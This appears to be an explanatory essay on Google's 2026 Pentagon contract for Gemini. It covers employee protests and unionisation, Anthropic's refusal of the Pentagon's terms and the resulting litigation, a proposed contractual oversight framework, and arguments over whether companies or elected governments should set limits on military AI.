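Under the 2026 contract, much depends on how carefully the officer checks the list. If the officer spends an hour on each building, the use is plainly within the reported terms. If the officer approves all ten in ten seconds, a critic would say there was no real oversight, but the reported terms set no minimum. Axios mentions a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation for a "five-second rule", meant to keep human operators from rubber-stamping decisions. Even that would be a low standard for a decision to bomb a building. If nobody checks the list, the Pentagon is doing what it agreed it "should not" do, and Google can't veto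 it. The same is true of the analyst's work if the messages come from millions of Americans and the law allows it.

A lethal autonomous weapon would also fall under the 2018 pledge, whose signatories promised not to "support" one. Turner argues that building AI for a military that wants these weapons, after giving up the right to restrict how the AI is used, looks very much like support. He notes the reply that failing to prohibit something is different from supporting it, but this is less convincing because Google has no way of finding out what the Pentagon is doing.

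No public evidence shows that the Pentagon has used Gemini to choose targets. In September 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that users of Maven, which Palantir took over after Google left, liked newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok fast. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Michael mentioned Gemini only as a hypothetical example of a model that might have fallen behind.

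### Petitions, resignations and a union

Google staff began to object before the contract was signed. Around the end of February 2026, as the Pentagon pressed AI companies to allow any lawful use of their AI, Turner organised a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of Gemini. About 250 people in Google DeepMind and Google's research division signed within a day or two. They asked Dean to do everything in his power to stop a deal that crossed their red lines on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In March, Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's terms, but he is not known to have threatened to leave Google over its own negotiations.

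In late April a larger group wrote to Sundar Pichai and asked him to refuse all classified work, arguing that Google could not otherwise be sure of avoiding the harms they feared. By the day before the deal became public, more than 580 people had signed the letter, including more than 20 directors and vice-presidents. The number soon passed 600, and by 4 May a Google DeepMind researcher put it at around a thousand, about a quarter of the number who had signed the Maven letter. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military. The researcher said that many colleagues did not know about the agreement because the company had never clearly announced it.

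Some employees resigned. Collins (2026), in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, reported that a Google director left in June over the military contracts. Turner published an essay that summer explaining a decision to quit without another job. In October Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on electricity grids, resigned over Google's contracts with the US and Israeli militaries. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that she had stopped work the day after the April announcement, using sick leave and holiday. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) cites a BBC report that other staff had left or were preparing to, but there is no reliable count of resignations.

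This list leaves out the leadership changes of August 2026 because nothing public connects them to the Pentagon contract. Hassabis moved from chief executive to chair, and Dean left to found a company with three colleagues, saying they wanted the fun and freedom of a start-up. Turner thinks Dean's departure honoured his 2018 pledge but concedes that no public information links it to the Pentagon. The headline of Nolan (2026), *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, points to different troubles at the laboratory.

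The protest that has lasted longest is a union campaign in London. In early May, members of the Communication Workers Union at Google DeepMind voted by 98 per cent to seek recognition, jointly with the union Unite, to represent about 1,000 staff. Only union members voted, so the result is weak evidence of opinion in the rest of the laboratory. According to Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, they want Google to end the US and Israeli militaries' use of its AI and restore its 2018 commitment on weapons and surveillance. They also want an independent ethics body, much as DeepMind's founders did in 2014, and a right for individuals to refuse projects on moral grounds.

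Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* reported on 20 May that Google had declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but had offered talks through Acas, the British conciliation service. The talks went badly, and on 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that rules on recognition disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), a union official accused management of treating the matter as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had acted in good faith from the outset. Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) said on 1 December that about 1,200 London staff would vote soon.

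If the unions win, British law will require Google to negotiate with them, but normally only over pay, hours and holiday, the three subjects Google named when it turned the unions down in May. Google would still have to agree to give staff a right to refuse military work or a say in which customers get Gemini. Staff would have to win that agreement through bargaining or by withholding their work on Gemini, and the union has said that withholding work may be part of the campaign.

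## Why did the restraint give way, and could it have held?

The restraint gave way partly because Google's staff had less power over military contracts than in 2018. In addition, no outsider could enforce it, Google had more to gain from government work, and its leaders had come to believe the work was right. All of this was already true when Google dropped the weapons exclusion in February 2025. The Pentagon's known threats against an AI company came a year later, so they can help explain only the contract of April 2026. Anthropic refused the same demands, which shows that refusal was possible, though Google had different owners and different things to lose.

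### Before the threats

Nobody outside Google could enforce the AI Principles, which made it easy for the company to drop the weapons exclusion in 2025. But this doesn't explain the timing, because the same was true in 2018 and the exclusion still lasted more than six years.

Money explains more. By 2025 Google had government customers in several countries, including some armies. Obsolete, a newsletter, quotes a report that Google gave Israel's military more access to its AI tools from the early days of the war in Gaza. A public ban on weapons work was awkward with such customers, even where it didn't strictly cover them. The Pentagon's AI contracts were small, though, for a company that earns hundreds of billions a year. If money was the motive, Google was probably thinking of government cloud computing as a whole, where a reputation for walking away from customers loses business.

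Google's rivals had also opened their models to military use. According to a timeline by Architecture of Quiet, OpenAI removed its ban on military applications in January 2024, and Anthropic put its Claude models on classified networks that November with Palantir and Amazon. Google could see that its own refusals no longer kept AI from the Pentagon. But according to the same timeline, Anthropic's terms still prohibited weapons design and surveillance. A supplier could evidently sell to the military at that time and keep limits, so competition explains why Google wanted the work better than why it deleted every exclusion.

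Hassabis's own explanation was that the world had become more dangerous and that democracies might lose. He seems to have meant it. In January 2026, before the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic broke out, he told staff that he was "very comfortable" with Google's approach and that "it's incumbent on us to work with democratically elected governments", according to Claw Times, which drew on a recording of the meeting. He had earlier worried about how Google might use DeepMind's technology in war. People often adopt beliefs that suit their employer, and an outsider can't tell how much of the change came from events in Ukraine or China and how much from working at Google.

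Staff might have stopped the rewrite in 2018. By 2025 Google had already ignored the letter from DeepMind employees, and current and former employees told Fortune (2026) that threats to resign and petitions with thousands of names no longer influenced the company. Turner's explanation in *Why I left Google DeepMind* is that Google would not care if 100 research engineers quit, but might care about ten people it couldn't easily replace. Consistent with this, when Jeff Dean and three colleagues decided to leave in August 2026, Pichai met them several times to try to change their minds. A few researchers may therefore have more leverage than anyone had in 2018, while ordinary employees have less.

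Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, suggested another motive. Asked in April 2025 why Google had dropped its promise, he speculated that it feared being "ill-treated by the current administration" if it refused to make weapons, though he said he had no inside information. Google changed the principles 15 days after Donald Trump returned to office. That timing makes his explanation plausible, but it would also fit a company that merely hoped to win business from the new government.

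### The threats of 2026

On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon gave all its AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use" of their products. In late February it gave Anthropic two days to drop the limits in its existing contract. The Pentagon threatened to cancel the contract if Anthropic refused, and to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts military contractors' use of a company's products. It also threatened to make Anthropic supply Claude anyway under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence.

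Turner told Google's lawyers that if this threat succeeded, the government could use it against Google in every later negotiation. He also wrote a memo predicting that Google would give in, because its large share of government contracts and its exposure to antitrust cases would make it easy for an unfriendly administration to hurt the company. Senior managers assured him throughout March that Google would not sign an "all lawful use" deal.

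The memo turned out to be right, but the threats probably had less effect than its argument implies. On 26 February, the day before Anthropic's deadline, Turner told colleagues about reports that Google had already accepted "all lawful purposes" for unclassified work and was close to accepting the same for classified work. Google then signed ten weeks before the Pentagon's own deadline. Google did not file a court brief in support of Anthropic, but Microsoft, another large government supplier, did and still got its classified agreement. The threats also don't explain why Google's terms were so weak, since OpenAI negotiated under the same pressure and reportedly kept more control.

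In March, *The New York Times* reported, in a passage that Turner reproduces, that some Pentagon officials were also reluctant to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven and several of its researchers had backed Anthropic in court. These officials feared Google would "bow out again". The protests may have delayed the deal, as Turner hopes, but they may also have made Google keener to prove itself reliable. No public evidence shows which effect was larger.

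### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic was willing to work for the military. It had won a Pentagon contract at the same time as Google, and it wanted assurances about only two uses, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. That is much less than DeepMind's founders had asked for in 2014. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to give up those limits, and the government carried out its threat to designate the company. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, first said that military contractors must stop using Claude altogether, then narrowed the ban to their work for the Pentagon.

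Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk twice, under different laws. In August 2026 a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). A month later the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude performing tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and authorised (Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems.

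On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

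Ownership is an obvious difference between the companies. Amodei co-founded Anthropic and still ran it in February 2026, when it was privately held, so the person who cared about the limits could also refuse the customer. Hassabis had sold his company twelve years earlier and answered to Pichai. But independence is clearly not enough. OpenAI had no parent company either, and it announced its own deal with the Pentagon on the day of Anthropic's deadline.

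Google's and Anthropic's exposure to the government is harder to compare. Google had more contracts and more legal trouble for officials to exploit. Anthropic was far smaller, and many of its big customers were also military contractors, so Hegseth's original order threatened a large part of its business. Turner thought the order looked like it could destroy the company. If the company with more at risk always gave way, Anthropic probably would have.

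Anthropic may also have had something to gain. Schneier on Security's *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* calls Amodei's stand "primarily posturing" and suggests that a heroic reputation among civil libertarians could be worth the lost contracts. It points out that Anthropic had taken the Pentagon's money and worked with Palantir, a surveillance company, without apparent qualms. If this is right, the limits are still real, but Google, which sells to everybody and has no comparable reputation to protect, would have gained less from the same refusal.

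Where each company had written its limits also mattered. Anthropic's were in its contract with the Pentagon, so the Pentagon had to ask for their removal, and the dispute became public. Google's were in a policy on its own website, which it could quickly edit. Even so, Anthropic's contract gave it only a partial view of what the Pentagon did. Turner notes that Amodei still doesn't know what part, if any, Claude played in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran.

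### Hassabis's case for trust

Hassabis told Mallaby that in his negotiations with Google he had wanted "trustless" safety arrangements, which would work even if the two sides did not trust each other. He came to think this unrealistic. He said that under real pressure a governance board "probably wouldn't do the right thing", and that anyone who writes firm rules years in advance will "probably draw the lines in the wrong places". So he decided to try "leaning into Google rather than leaning out". He would earn the trust of Google's executives through shared successes and take part in the discussion when a safety question came up.

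DeepMind's history gives him some support. The ethics board met once, and the 2014 condition applied to DeepMind's technology, which made it nearly impossible to enforce after the merger with Google Brain. But neither failure shows that structure can't work. The founders never got a board with outside members and the power to block a contract, so nobody knows how one would have acted under pressure. A badly drawn restriction can also be revised, with notice and reasons, but Google removed its restriction altogether.

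Turner replies that an executive involved in the decisions faces the same critical moment as a board member, with less transparency and worse incentives. The executive owns shares, has friends among the people he would need to oppose, and wants to keep thinking well of the company. Turner also observes that Hassabis adopted this philosophy only after Google had refused to let DeepMind become more independent. Hassabis would have needed some such view to stay, though the timing doesn't make it wrong.

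Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, treats the Pentagon contract as the test of Hassabis's bet on trust. The bet did badly by that test, because the reported terms contain no binding limit even though Hassabis was chief executive of the laboratory that built the model. Turner concedes that Hassabis's presence may have averted something worse. A defender of the bet could also cite Google's departure from a drone contest, but according to the records that decision came from an ethics review, which is a structural safeguard rather than a matter of trust.

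Personal influence also depends on keeping the job. When Hassabis gave up the chief executive's post in August 2026, staff asked whether he would "retain real influence over DeepMind's direction", in the words of Fortune (2026), and some wondered whether he would eventually leave the company. eNCA's *Google-parent Alphabet shakes up AI division* (2026) describes his new role as more focused on "long-term strategy". His successors have no obligation to exercise the restraint he hoped to exercise.

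### Turner's framework

Turner spent part of his holiday writing a structure that Google might accept. He later published a version for any AI company as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, which sets out two standards.

Under the standard on force, a company's AI may not be part of a system that selects and attacks targets unless an identifiable person makes an independent judgement about each attack. A system fails the standard if it produces recommendations too quickly for anyone to evaluate, even if a human officially approves every one. An officer who approved ten buildings as targets in ten seconds would break the standard, but Google's reported contract does not settle whether this would be allowed. The standard exempts defences against incoming missiles, logistics and most intelligence analysis.

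The standard on profiling forbids using AI to turn bulk data into profiles or risk scores of people who are not already specific subjects of investigation. It covers data that an agency bought from commercial brokers, where a gap in US law worried the experts on Google's contract. It also protects foreigners, though less strictly, and allows more profiling in war zones.

Seven senior employees would check contracts against these standards. The company's chief scientist would appoint four from AI research, two from the division that sells to governments and one with independent expertise. They would have ten working days, extendable by another ten, to review any contract that might involve targeting or profiling. Contracts for work such as translation or maintenance could start at once.

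The review body could not block anything. A yearly report to the company's AI staff would state how many times the chief executive had overridden the body's findings. Management could abolish the body only after giving 30 days' notice and disclosing any unresolved findings. Turner designed these rules so that Google could not weaken the body as quietly as it had weakened the 2018 principles.

The proposal is modest in some ways. The public would learn nothing from the yearly report, and Turner made the body's deliberations legally privileged, so that people suing the company could not obtain them. That would have made the framework easier for Google's lawyers to accept, but it would also have protected the company from the outsiders best placed to enforce its promises. He also made the whole arrangement depend on the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who left Google less than five months later.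 In the published version, the chair takes over the body if the chief scientist leaves.

The framework demanded much more of the customer. It rejected "all lawful use" as a standard and required agencies to show the company their legal reasoning. Any use involving targeting or profiling had to run on the company's own cloud, where staff could monitor and suspend it. A disconnected military network could get only models with those abilities removed. The Pentagon wanted general-purpose models on classified networks, so this clause alone would probably have ended the negotiation.

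Google never put the proposal to the Pentagon. Turner described it to Dean over lunch on 17 March and suggested that Dean lead the review body, but Dean did not take it up. On 1 April Turner wrote to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the document. They passed him to more junior colleagues, who liked it but said an answer would take months. Google signed on 27 April. This account is Turner's alone, and he says readers can't verify his descriptions of private conversations. A busy policy team might well fail to assess a 25-page document from a research scientist in under four weeks, even if nobody had decided to suppress it.

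Turner agrees that the Pentagon would have refused his terms, but he answers that Google could then have walked away, and that if it had shown independence earlier it might have formed a common front with Anthropic and OpenAI. They would have had to form it before 27 February, when OpenAI made its deal. It would not have kept AI from the military, since xAI was willing to supply it and, as Schneier on Security notes, the Pentagon had already deployed dozens of models whose parameters anyone can download. But good models cannot be replaced instantly. In September, some seven months after it designated Anthropic, the Pentagon was still moving its classified work off Claude. Three refusals at once would have given the companies a real bargaining position, at least for a while.

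### The case for leaving limits to elected governments

A defender of Google would say that it corrected a mistake. The founders set their condition eight years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and people may reasonably change their minds about military work after such an event. If Google made its promise to the founders, Hassabis was also one of the people entitled to release Google from it, and he co-wrote the 2025 announcement. These arguments are a decent defence of the decision, but they do little to justify telling people that nothing had changed.

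Technology analyst Ben Thompson goes further in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, written during the Anthropic dispute in March 2026, by asking who should decide how the United States uses its military power. The defence department answers to an elected president, while Amodei is "not elected and not accountable to the public", so nobody voted for the limits he imposes on the armed forces. The same is true of Pichai and Hassabis. People who like their limits might feel differently about an executive who refused to let the army use AI to defend an ally. The more powerful AI becomes, the stranger it would be for a few companies to hold a veto over national defence.

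Thompson also argues that if AI really is comparable to nuclear weapons, as Amodei has suggested, no government will let a private company control how it uses the technology. TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson* (2026) says he is describing how states behave, without endorsing the Pentagon's conduct. The blogger John Gruber (2026) draws the moral conclusion more directly, reading Thompson's column as a case against rule by corporations, but he also complains that Congress is absent from the affair.

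The best reply to Thompson is that Congress has passed no law on military uses of AI. Birchtree, another blog, points out that the Pentagon was therefore not enforcing rules made by elected representatives when it issued its demands. The president's election gives those demands some democratic authority, but much less than a statute would. The podcaster Rob Wiblin adds that people can care about who makes a decision and still consider what the decision would be.

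Thompson's argument also supports Google's decision to give up any veto over operations more strongly than its decision to offer Gemini for every lawful purpose. A supplier that declines in advance to sell for certain purposes leaves the government free to buy elsewhere, and the government did so within weeks of Anthropic's refusal. The Pentagon had also signed a contract containing Anthropic's limits.

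Turner and Thompson disagree less than they appear to. Turner's framework lets a company drop either standard once Congress passes substantial legislation, and he says in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that legislation is eventually necessary. They disagree about who should set the limits until then. Thompson would leave that to the executive branch, which is also the customer, while Turner would have the supplier set its own limits and accept that it may lose the sale.
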